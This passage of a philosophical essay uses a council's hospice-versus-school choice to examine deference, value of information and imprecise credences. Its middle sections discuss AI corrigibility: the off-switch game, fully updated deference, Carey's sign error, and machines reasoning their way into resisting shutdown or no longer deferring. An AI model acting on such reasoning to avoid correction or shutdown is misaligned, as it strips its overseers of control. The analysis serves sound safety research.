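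Which explanation is more plausible depends on the details of the experiment. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's participants had a week to think between postponing a choice and making it. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people faced 75 choices among lotteries and could defer any of them for a fee of 0.5 euros or pounds, without the week's delay. They had less opportunity to learn, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for their deferring. But the experimenters drew only one of the 75 choices for payment, and charged the fee only if the person had deferred that one. The expected cost of deferring a choice was therefore less than one cent or penny, and people might pay that to avoid the effort of thinking about a choice that would probably never count.

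Another way to detect indifference is to let people choose more than one option. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) gives participants some money and lets them select one or more items from each menu. The experimenters later draw one menu. Participants who selected everything on it get one item at random and keep all the money, so indifferent people lose nothing by revealing their indifference. This helps to distinguish people who are happy with either option from people who can't rank them, but the second group would still include both people who don't know the ranking and people for whom there is none.

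How an experimenter asks the question can also change the answer. The 2018 paper describes a study of two programmes for controlling pollution on a beach. When people chose directly between the programmes, 48 per cent of 104 favoured one of them, but only 12 per cent of 170 favoured it when they instead adjusted a programme until the two seemed equally good. The councillors could check their adviser by asking her both kinds of question. If she chooses the school when they ask which project to fund, but her answer favours the hospice when they ask how large a grant would make the two equal, they should give little weight to either answer.

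They could also ask what she would pay for another week, first with access to new evidence and then without it. If she would pay only for the week with the evidence, she probably thinks there is something to learn. She could be wrong, but her experience of both institutions may still help her judge whether there is, even though she can't rank the projects.

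## Why a confident agent stops deferring

If the councillors keep consulting good advisers, they should have less and less reason to consult another, and eventually they should vote. This is fine for a council, but more worrying for a machine whose makers hoped to keep control of it by leaving it unsure what they want. Once the machine has learned all it can from people, it may have no reason to let them overrule it.

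An agent stops asking because it is confident of the answer or because it believes that no more evidence is available. Having a precise credence about everything is not enough to make it stop, since it can have precise credences while still being unsure of the answer and expecting more evidence.

### Precision, confidence and exhausted evidence

A credence can be precise without being confident, since it can be exactly one half. The value of perfect information about the hospice and the school is the probability that the councillors' present choice is wrong, multiplied by the 10 they would lose by making that mistake. If their credence that the school is better is p, the information is worth the smaller of 10p and 10(1 − p).

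| Credence that the school is better | Can an inquiry settle it? | Value of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 5 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | No | 0 |

All four credences are equally precise, so precision can't explain why the value falls. The councillors have the most to gain from asking when their credence is exactly one half, provided that someone can give them relevant information.

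To predict whether an agent will ask for more evidence, we need to know what it expects that evidence to show, as well as its current credence. Suppose the councillors hear 40 witnesses, who split evenly between the projects, and their credence is one half both before and after the hearings. If they expected the first witness to be right 75 per cent of the time, her evidence was worth 2.5 to them. But the next witness's evidence is worth nothing to them if the even split has persuaded them that witnesses can only guess.

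The more confident an agent is, the more reliable an adviser must also be before the agent should defer, as with the foundation's leader. If the councillors have credence p that the school is the better choice and an adviser recommends the hospice, they should switch only if she is more than p likely to be right. An agent that is 99 per cent sure should defer only to someone who is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

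Few people are that reliable about anything, and probably nobody is about hard comparisons, so an agent can stop deferring on these long before it is nearly certain. If the best available adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, an agent with a credence of 0.65 that the school is better would fund the school whatever the adviser said.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that making a machine uncertain about its goals won't make it accept correction for long. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument with a machine that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch.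 The machine takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips, and now has a credence of one half in each of the other two theories.

Suppose the machine's best work is worth 100 if it makes what people want and 0 otherwise. Let h be the value, under the right theory, of what people would achieve after switching the machine off. The machine could also stop people from switching it off and keep learning. Let a be the probability that it would then identify the right theory, and c the value lost by resisting and learning.

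| What the machine does | Expected value by its own credences |
|---|---|
| Keeps making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Makes only red paperclips | 50 |
| Makes only yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off | h |
| Resists, learns what they want, then makes it | 100a − c |

Without the last option, the machine should let people switch it off if h is above 50. People can be worse than the machine at making things and still be worth deferring to, because they know what to make. The case for deferring gets stronger as the number of theories grows. If there were 100 equally likely theories, and work that served one was worthless on the rest, h would only have to be above 1.

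The last option removes most of this advantage. People's choice is now preferable only if h is also greater than 100a − c. If the machine is 95 per cent likely to identify the right theory and resisting reduces the expected value by 5, h must be above 90. People's choice could still be preferable if resisting lost much more value, or if people would soon replace the machine with a better one that served the right theory. But a machine that is much more capable than people, and expects to remain so, will usually prefer to learn what they know and then do the work itself.

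The machine can reason this way before it has learned anything. It cannot predict which theory it will end up with, but it can predict that acting on what it learns will be worth about 90. If h is 60, it has a reason to stop anyone from ending its inquiry today, when it is most uncertain. That reason comes from the value of information, which also gave the councillors their reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized the possibility when they introduced the off-switch game. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They note that if it had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide whether to act. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* likewise lists the assumption that the game is played only once among three on which the result depends. ("Corrigible" describes a machine that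 accepts correction.)

Designers can't keep the machine deferring by making the right theory impossible to learn. The machine has a reason to defer only if it believes that what people do depends on which theory is right, because otherwise it has no reason to think that they would choose better than it would. But if it believes that, it can learn the theory by watching them.

### Averaging what remains

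The machine may still be uncertain after learning everything it can. If it maximizes expected value, it then weights the utility functions by its remaining credences, as the councillors do with moral hypotheses, and acts on the average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is well known that an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function acts exactly as if it were certain of the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. Its remaining uncertainty therefore doesn't make it cautious or deferential.

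Suppose a machine has read every report on the hospice and the school and questioned every councillor, but still has a credence of one half that the school is better. The two projects tie on average, as they did for the councillors, so the machine will behave like one that is certain they are equally good. It will fund the larger hospice if the donor offers chairs, or even a single cushion. A councillor with the same evidence may still say that neither project seems better and want another week.

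Yudkowsky's argument is about people who know what they want. The councillors don't know which project is better, so a machine that learns from them will run out of evidence sooner, and it may be fully updated with its credence still evenly split between the projects.

On the ignorance view, the machine is right not to defer. If the councillors would now choose arbitrarily, deferring to them is worth 0.5, while funding the larger hospice is worth 1. If they had to vote, they ought to fund it too. On Chang's view, the machine has misunderstood the choice. If the projects are on a par, neither had a hidden advantage of 10 for the machine to include in its average, and the councillors could have committed themselves to one of them. The machine took that opportunity from them by acting first, and its calculation doesn't count this as a loss.

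If a designer told the machine to defer whenever two options tie, the instruction would hardly ever apply, because even a small advantage for one option breaks the tie.

### Stuart Russell's replies

Alexander's post includes replies from Stuart Russell, whose group developed the off-switch game, and answers from Yudkowsky. Russell points out that the theorem about the game covers any action the machine might propose, including "do nothing and keep observing". The machine should therefore announce that it plans to keep observing, and give people the chance to switch it off, unless it is already certain what they will decide. He sees no problem with continued observation if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

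This is a good reply if the machine thinks continuing might be worse than stopping, but in Alexander's example it gives that possibility no credence. On both remaining theories, continuing is worth about 90 and letting people switch it off is worth 60. The machine is certain that a rational person would let it continue, so it has to treat the programmer's lunge for the switch as a mistake. The programmer lunged because people want neither paperclips nor staples, but that isn't true on any of the machine's theories.

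Stuart Russell replies that the machine could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility a starting credence of zero. He adds that a small error in its goals would do little harm, because people who got 99.9 per cent of what the right goals would give them would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

His claim about small errors is true as stated, because he measures the error by how much people lose. Designers don't know the right goals either, so they would have to measure it another way. A machine might agree with the councillors on 999 of 1,000 grants but omit one value, such as whether residents consent to being moved. If it gained enough power to pursue its other goals at the expense of that value, the loss could be very large.

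Yudkowsky answers that a machine can stop exploring before it is certain, once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering. He thinks that with any learning rule people now know how to write, the machine's average over the values it considers possible will at that point be far from what people value. He also argues that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that needs no correction rather than one that accepts it. If the designers had left out a line of code, the machine would not let them put it back.

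Stuart Russell also objects to the complaint that a learning rule only moves the problem up a level. He argues that someone who can't compute the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a method for finding it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning people's values is almost certainly much simpler than a list of those values. Russell and Yudkowsky therefore agree that designers have less to get right than if they had to specify every value, but disagree about whether designers can get even that much right. Alexander doesn't judge between them, but says the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people's values that nobody can correct.

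### Justified and misplaced confidence

Suppose four advisers, each right 75 per cent of the time, all tell a machine that the school is better. If their errors are independent, the machine's credence that this is true should rise from one half to about 0.99, and perfect information is then worth only 0.12. The machine would be right to stop asking, and right to fund the school even if a fifth adviser, who is right 90 per cent of the time, then recommended the hospice.

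Now suppose that the four advisers had the same teacher and were all repeating her opinion. They provide only as much evidence as one of them, so the credence should be 0.75 and perfect information is worth 2.5. The machine should follow the fifth adviser. If it assumes the four opinions were independent, it will ignore the fifth adviser and believe it has good reason to. Hearing the same opinion from more of the teacher's students would only make it more confident.

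If an agent's starting credences and its model of human evidence are right, it does no harm, on average, by the values it is trying to serve when it stops deferring. If either is wrong, it may stop deferring just when people most need to correct it. Neth imagines a machine that is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. It suspects that people's signals may be misleading, so it goes ahead without asking, and nobody could restore the sky if the machine was wrong.

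Designers can make a robot more willing to defer to a person by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value a robot would produce as its designers added uncertainty. Beyond a certain point it produced less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Carey's sign error

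More uncertainty might not help if the machine is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a small game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a person's goals while learning them from what she does.

The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, while the machine correctly thinks that the two values are equally likely. The person recommends an action, and the machine can learn about θ from the recommendation.

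In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both are more than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of the total, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. These losses lower the average result by 2.5, and the other 95 per cent of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever she does.

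An off switch does not help if a faulty machine can decide whether to obey it, because the machine expects to do well by carrying on. The machine is uncertain about θ and could learn its value from the person, but neither value would give it a reason to stop. Similarly, a council's machine might be unsure how many children will keep playing their instruments and ask about that repeatedly, when its fault is that a programmer entered pain relief as a cost.

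Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume the machine's beliefs after learning are correct. An error in its starting credences could have the same effect as the sign error. He argues that to be safe in this way, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, but reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable.

Carey also considers other researchers' test for detecting bad models. The machine obeys people for a while and checks whether its model predicts their instructions. If the model predicts badly, the machine defers from then on. The test fails if the machine confuses two actions, because it can correctly predict what it thinks people are doing and still do the wrong thing itself. The same could happen with hard comparisons. If a machine records "I can't say which is better" and "they are equally good"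 as the same answer, it may predict the councillors' recorded answers perfectly, pass the test, and then treat their hesitation as a tie.

### Reading people's actions differently

A machine can become impossible to correct even if it has no bugs and isn't very confident. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, and the robot has to work out which. After two blocks, she can put the next one at the side or on top. Shape A requires the side, but shape B allows either.

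The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone. Someone who wanted A would always choose the side, and someone who wanted B would choose it half the time. If the robot's credence in A was b, seeing her choose the side raises it to:

New credence in A = 2b / (1 + b)

This is above one half only if b was above one third. If b was 0.3, it rises to about 0.46, so the robot completes B with the last block. It also completes B if she chooses the top instead. So if the robot starts with a credence of more than two thirds in the wrong shape, she cannot get the right one, even if the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake.

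Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot interpret her action as a message. It should assume that she chooses her action knowing how a literal-minded robot would respond. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to avoid any suggestion of A, so putting it on the side shows that she wants A, however sure the robot was that she wanted B. They prove that this works in one step for a class of problems in which each goal can be matched with a different action, and they tested it on the blocks.

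This answers part of Yudkowsky's challenge, because it lets people overturn a confident belief with a single action. But the right goal must still be on the robot's list. A person who wanted a third shape could not tell the robot so by placing a block. And a councillor who finds it hard to choose between the two projects has no settled goal to signal.

### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that people who expect machines to resist shutdown overlook the information a machine would get from a request to stop. He is responding to a different theorem, but his point also applies to Yudkowsky's argument. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine that would rather keep running might change its mind if someone urgently asked it to stop, because the request is credible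 evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. If the machine cares about respecting people's wishes, the request would also give it a new reason to comply.

A request to stop can justify stopping even if catastrophe remains unlikely. Suppose a machine expects to gain 10 by carrying on, but the request gives it a 1 per cent credence that carrying on would cause a large loss instead. It should stop if that loss is greater than 990.

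Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance has to defend the assumption that the machine would be badly confused about people's wishes, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. He is right that uncertainty and learning don't lead to resistance by themselves. But Carey's sign error shows how a machine could be confused in this way while learning from people exactly as its designers intended. Neither argument establishes how often designers will make such errors.

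Thorstad's reply is weaker for hard comparisons. If the councillors urgently ask a machine not to release a toxic gas, they give it strong evidence that something is wrong. But if they ask it not to fund the hospice yet, because neither project seems better to them, they tell it only what it already knew, so it has no new reason to think that funding the hospice would be a mistake.

One alternative is to make people's control independent of how much the machine still has to learn. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. In his game, the person gets 0.9 on average, instead of a loss, when the machine has to obey the switch, but the machine will avoid the switch if it finds a way to. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires a machine that is already trying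 to serve a person's interests, and offers a method for making a machine accept changes whatever its goal. A council could apply the same idea with a standing order that only councillors may sign a building contract, however sure the machine is about which project is better.

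## Whether imprecise credences preserve the reason to ask

If a machine's credence is exactly one half, a single cushion is enough to make it fund the larger hospice, even if the councillors still find the choice hard. One remedy is to give the machine an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single number. Each function gives every claim a precise probability, and the machine updates each function separately when evidence arrives. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) compare the set to a committee whose members agree about values but have different precise credences.

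Suppose the machine's credence that the school is better by 10, rather than worse by 10, is the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The school's expected choiceworthiness then runs from −4 to 4, while the larger hospice is worth 1. Some credences in the interval favour the school and others favour the larger hospice, and a small change to either project would not make them all agree. The machine therefore reacts to small improvements much as the councillors do.

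It also has a reason to ask anyone who knows the answer. At a credence of p, an informed choice is worth 9p + 1, which is more than either project is worth without the answer for every p from 0.3 to 0.7. So asking is better at every member's credence.

When the credences in the set rank the options differently, the machine needs a rule for choosing. Gamma-maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expectation across the set is highest. (Moon's maximin compares worst outcomes instead of lowest expectations.) Gamma-maximin selects the larger hospice, because its lowest expectation is 1 and the school's is −4. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expectation on at least one credence in the set, so it also permits the school, which has the highest expectation if p is above 0.55.

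### Advice that blurs a clear choice

Both rules have problems when the informant is imperfect. Suppose there are no chairs, and the school is worth either 10 more than the hospice or 9 less, with a precise credence of one half in each. The school's expected value is 0.5 higher, so the councillors should fund it if they vote now. They can first hear an adviser for free, but all they know about her reliability is that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, whichever project is better. She may be very perceptive, or so misguided that they should do the opposite of what she recommends.

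| Her reliability | School's expected choiceworthiness if she recommends the school | If she recommends the hospice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | −7.1 |

Before she speaks, the councillors' credence that the school is better is exactly one half. Afterwards it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever project she names. Philosophers call this dilation. The school's lowest expected value is now −7.1 and the hospice is still worth 0, so councillors who follow the worst-case rule will fund the hospice.

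They can foresee that they will end up with 0 if they listen to her and 0.5 if they vote now. They should therefore refuse her free advice, and even give up any amount less than 0.5 to avoid hearing it.

Good's theorem applies to each committee member, who would welcome the advice if they controlled the vote. A member who puts the adviser's reliability at 0.9 would do what she recommends and expect 4.05. A member who puts it at 0.1 would do the opposite and also expect 4.05. But the theorem fails for the members as a group, because they all know the committee will fund the hospice whatever the adviser says, and they all think that is worse than funding the school today.

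In Bradley and Steele's example, ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns in some unknown way, ten to each urn, and a fair coin decides which urn supplies a marble. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1. Once the agent learns which urn it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so a cautious agent turns the bet down and would therefore pay up to 1 not to be told. Bradley and Steele credit the basic result to earlier work, including "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008) by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, which showed that agents with imprecise credences may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. Grünwald and Halpern, in "When Ignorance is Bliss", likewise argue that such agents are sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to their prediction.

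The example works without the seemingly far-fetched assumption that the adviser might be right only 10 per cent of the time. If her reliability lies between 0.45 and 0.9, the school's lowest expected value after she recommends it is −0.45, and cautious councillors will still refuse to hear her. If it lies between 0.6 and 0.9, they will follow her advice, which is then worth at least 1.2. With an upper limit of 0.9, they should ask only if the lower limit is above about 0.53.

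So a cautious agent still has a reason to ask people who are definitely more reliable than chance. That may be enough for hotels, but a reliability of one half is much harder to rule out when nobody can check the judgements. Hard moral comparisons are judgements of this kind, and they were the cases in which the set of credences was supposed to help.

### Permission to ask

E-admissibility does slightly better. It permits both projects after either recommendation, so the councillors can't predict what they will do. For a member who puts the adviser's reliability at 0.9, asking is worth 4.05 if the council follows her advice, −3.55 if it does the opposite, 0.5 if it funds the school regardless, and 0 if it funds the hospice regardless. Voting now is worth 0.5, which is within that range. Bradley and Steele treat one plan as worse than another, by one member's credence, only if the first plan's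 highest possible value is below the second's lowest. By that test, the councillors may ask or refuse. If paying were the only way to avoid her advice, they could pay any amount below 4.05.

Bradley and Steele prove that getting free evidence is always at least permitted. Whatever the result, the rule permits the option that a given member of the committee then thinks best, so the committee might do what that member would have done alone. By Good's theorem, that would be at least as good, by the member's credence, as choosing without the evidence. Refusing therefore can't be better than everything that asking might lead to. They prove this for a slightly more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better on every credence, and note that it also holds for Levi's rule.

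They present the problem as a conflict among three claims: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that imprecise credences are rational, and that every plausible rule for imprecise credences allows such payments. They resolve it by weakening the first claim, so that refusing free evidence may be permissible but should never be the only permissible choice. They think no rule can do better. A rule that ranks all options despite imprecise credences must violate independence, the principle that a preference between two options shouldn't change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Agents who violate independence are sometimes required to refuse information. If the rule leaves some options unranked, agents may still be permitted to refuse information, but they are not required to.

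This defends the rationality of imprecise credences better than it defends the reason to ask. Showing that someone may either ask or not ask gives them no reason to ask. Choices that are each permitted can also combine into a worse course than one that was available. The councillors are permitted to hear the adviser, and then permitted to fund the hospice whichever project she names. That course is worth 0 by every credence in the set, and they could have had 0.5 by voting at once.

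Imprecise credences also give a machine little reason to defer once it has run out of evidence. In the earlier case with the chairs on offer, the machine's credence p runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If the councillors would now choose arbitrarily, letting them choose is worth 10p − 4.5. That is never more than the better project is worth, and equals it only at p = 0.55. Levi's rule therefore allows the machine to hand over the choice, but any further loss from doing so, however small, would rule it out. Under the worst-case rule, the machine funds the larger hospice itself, because handing over the choice could be worth as little as −1.5.

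### Sticking to a plan

The cautious councillors refuse advice because they predict what they will do after hearing it and treat that as fixed. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, and Ye points out in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that the arguments for refusing free evidence all depend on it. A resolute agent instead picks the plan that looks best beforehand and carries it out, even if it later stops looking best. Ye argues that more free evidence never makes such an agent do worse by its earlier standards, because evidence only adds to the plans it can choose from.

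In the adviser's case, this removes the reason to refuse her advice but doesn't restore the reason to ask for it. Following her recommendation has a worst-case expectation of −3.55, and so does doing the opposite. Funding the hospice regardless is worth 0, and funding the school regardless is worth 0.5. Resolute councillors who follow the worst-case rule should therefore fund the school whatever she recommends, as they would have done without her. Bradley and Steele similarly remark that a sensible person ignores useless evidence and doesn't pay to avoid it.

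Resoluteness is also controversial. After hearing her, the councillors would have to fund a school that they would reject if they applied their rule afresh. Ye doesn't try to settle whether rational people should do that. A council could stick to its plan by passing a binding motion before she speaks, but the motion would commit it to disregarding her.

*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) sets aside sequences of choices and asks whether agents with imprecise credences treat their better-informed selves as experts. The most obvious test is whether they would now adopt any credence they knew they would have after learning more. The councillors fail this test because their credence is one half today, though they know it will spread from 0.1 to 0.9 whatever the adviser says. Molinari rejects the test as too strict and proposes two weaker ones, which imprecise agents always pass. He accepts that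 the same agents may still pay to avoid evidence. If he is right, the councillors respect evidence in a legitimate sense, but not in one that would lead them to call the adviser.

### Caution about risk and doubts about updating

These results matter for the off-switch game because the robot waits for the person only if it values what it would learn from her decision. Neth argues that designers might have good reason to give a machine imprecise credences, since it will often have too little information for exact ones. Designers who did so would lose the guarantee that the machine prefers to learn what people want.

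Neth makes the same point about aversion to risk. In the theory Lara Buchak defends, an agent values an option by starting from its worst result and adding each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of getting at least that much. For a risk-averse agent, the weight is smaller than the probability. In Ye's example, the weight is the probability squared, so an even chance counts for a quarter.

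| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) | Value now | Value after learning that state 3 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Riskier option | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

If the agent chooses now, it takes the safer option. If it first finds out whether state 3 holds, it will switch to the riskier option when the answer is no, and it will get 0 from either option when the answer is yes. Finding out therefore gives it the same payoffs as choosing the riskier option now, which it values at only 0.14, so it should turn down the information even though it is free. An agent that maximized expected value would choose the riskier option with or without the information and would lose nothing by learning.

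Even agents who maximize expected value can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information if they are unsure whether they will conditionalize on it (Neth 2023, *Rational Aversion to Information*). Suppose the councillors know that the adviser is right exactly 53 per cent of the time. Her advice then raises the expected value of their choice from 0.5 to 0.535. But if they mistakenly took her recommendation as evidence for the other project, the expected value would be −0.035. If the chance of this mistake is above about 6 per cent, they should vote without hearing her.

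Neth gives two reasons to think that machines would have doubts of this kind. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real machines can at best approximate it. Any machine is also a physical system that can malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced one would realize this. Neth concludes that proving that machines will defer requires strong assumptions, which real machines may not satisfy.

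That is a good argument against guarantees, but it doesn't show that doubts about updating would often stop a machine from asking. In the councillors' case, misreading even a perfectly reliable adviser would leave them only 5 worse off than voting now. If the chance of misreading her is 1 per cent, they should refuse only advice that would otherwise be worth less than about 0.05. Small doubts about updating lead to refusing valuable advice only when a misreading could be disastrous. Imprecise credences are more damaging, since the cautious councillors turn away an adviser who, for all they know, is right 90 per cent of the time.

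### Whether confidence is comparable too

Some people who hold the ignorance view can't adopt this remedy. Dorr and colleagues defend the view with a principle about all comparative expressions, including "more confident". They argue that if the principle makes all careers comparable, it also makes all credences precise, even those of irrational people.

Dorr and colleagues use urns to measure confidence. Someone who knows that 37 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and that the draw is fair, has a credence of 0.37 that the ball drawn will be red. By Comparability, a councillor's confidence that the school is better is greater than, less than or equal to this. The same holds for any other proportion of red balls. The proportions below the councillor's confidence and those above it meet at a single number. Dorr and colleagues think that this number meets every reasonable requirement for a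 measure of confidence, so it is the councillor's credence.

John Maynard Keynes rejected this kind of conclusion in 1921. He thought that when we set out for a walk, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. Dorr and colleagues reply, much as they do about preferences, that people don't always know how confident they are. A councillor who can't say whether their credence is 0.4 or 0.6 may still have a precise credence. It may also be vague which number the word "credence" picks out, but they doubt that using a set of credences instead would help, because it would be just as vague which set the councillor has.

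The edges of the set also cause a practical problem. A cautious council that puts the adviser's lowest possible reliability at 0.52 will refuse to hear her, and one that puts it at 0.53 will invite her in. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) argues that sets are open to the same charge of arbitrariness that made people give up single numbers. Carr would replace sets with precise credences and uncertainty about what to believe. That should appeal to defenders of the ignorance view, who already say the same about value. But if the councillors think the evidence is equally likely to support 0.3 or 0.7, and they average the two, they return to one half, and a cushion will again decide the matter.

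A designer who accepts Comparability could still program a machine to store a set of probabilities and apply the worst-case rule to it. Dorr and colleagues allow technical terms, and their argument concerns how confident an agent is, not which rule it should follow. The set would then be a safety device instead of a description of what the machine believes, and it could make the machine turn down useful advice. For example, if the machine's actual credences imply that the adviser has a 70 per cent chance of being right, then by those credences hearing her raises the value of the choice from 0.5 to 2.15, but the device makes the machine refuse to hear her.

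Levi's rule fits their view better. They distinguish what people may do from what people ought to do, so they could accept the rule as an account of what the councillors may do. Whether the councillors ought to ask would still depend on their precise credences, known or unknown.

People who hold the ignorance view for other reasons are freer to accept imprecise credences. Donald Regan's argument from practical reason concerns goodness, so someone could accept it while denying that all degrees of confidence are comparable. However, a common argument for imprecise credences applies the small-improvement argument to confidence. The councillors are neither more confident that the school is better nor more confident that it isn't, and one more slightly favourable report on music lessons doesn't change that, so it seems that they weren't at exactly one half. Anyone who accepts this reasoning about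 confidence but rejects it about the hospice and the chairs has to explain the difference.
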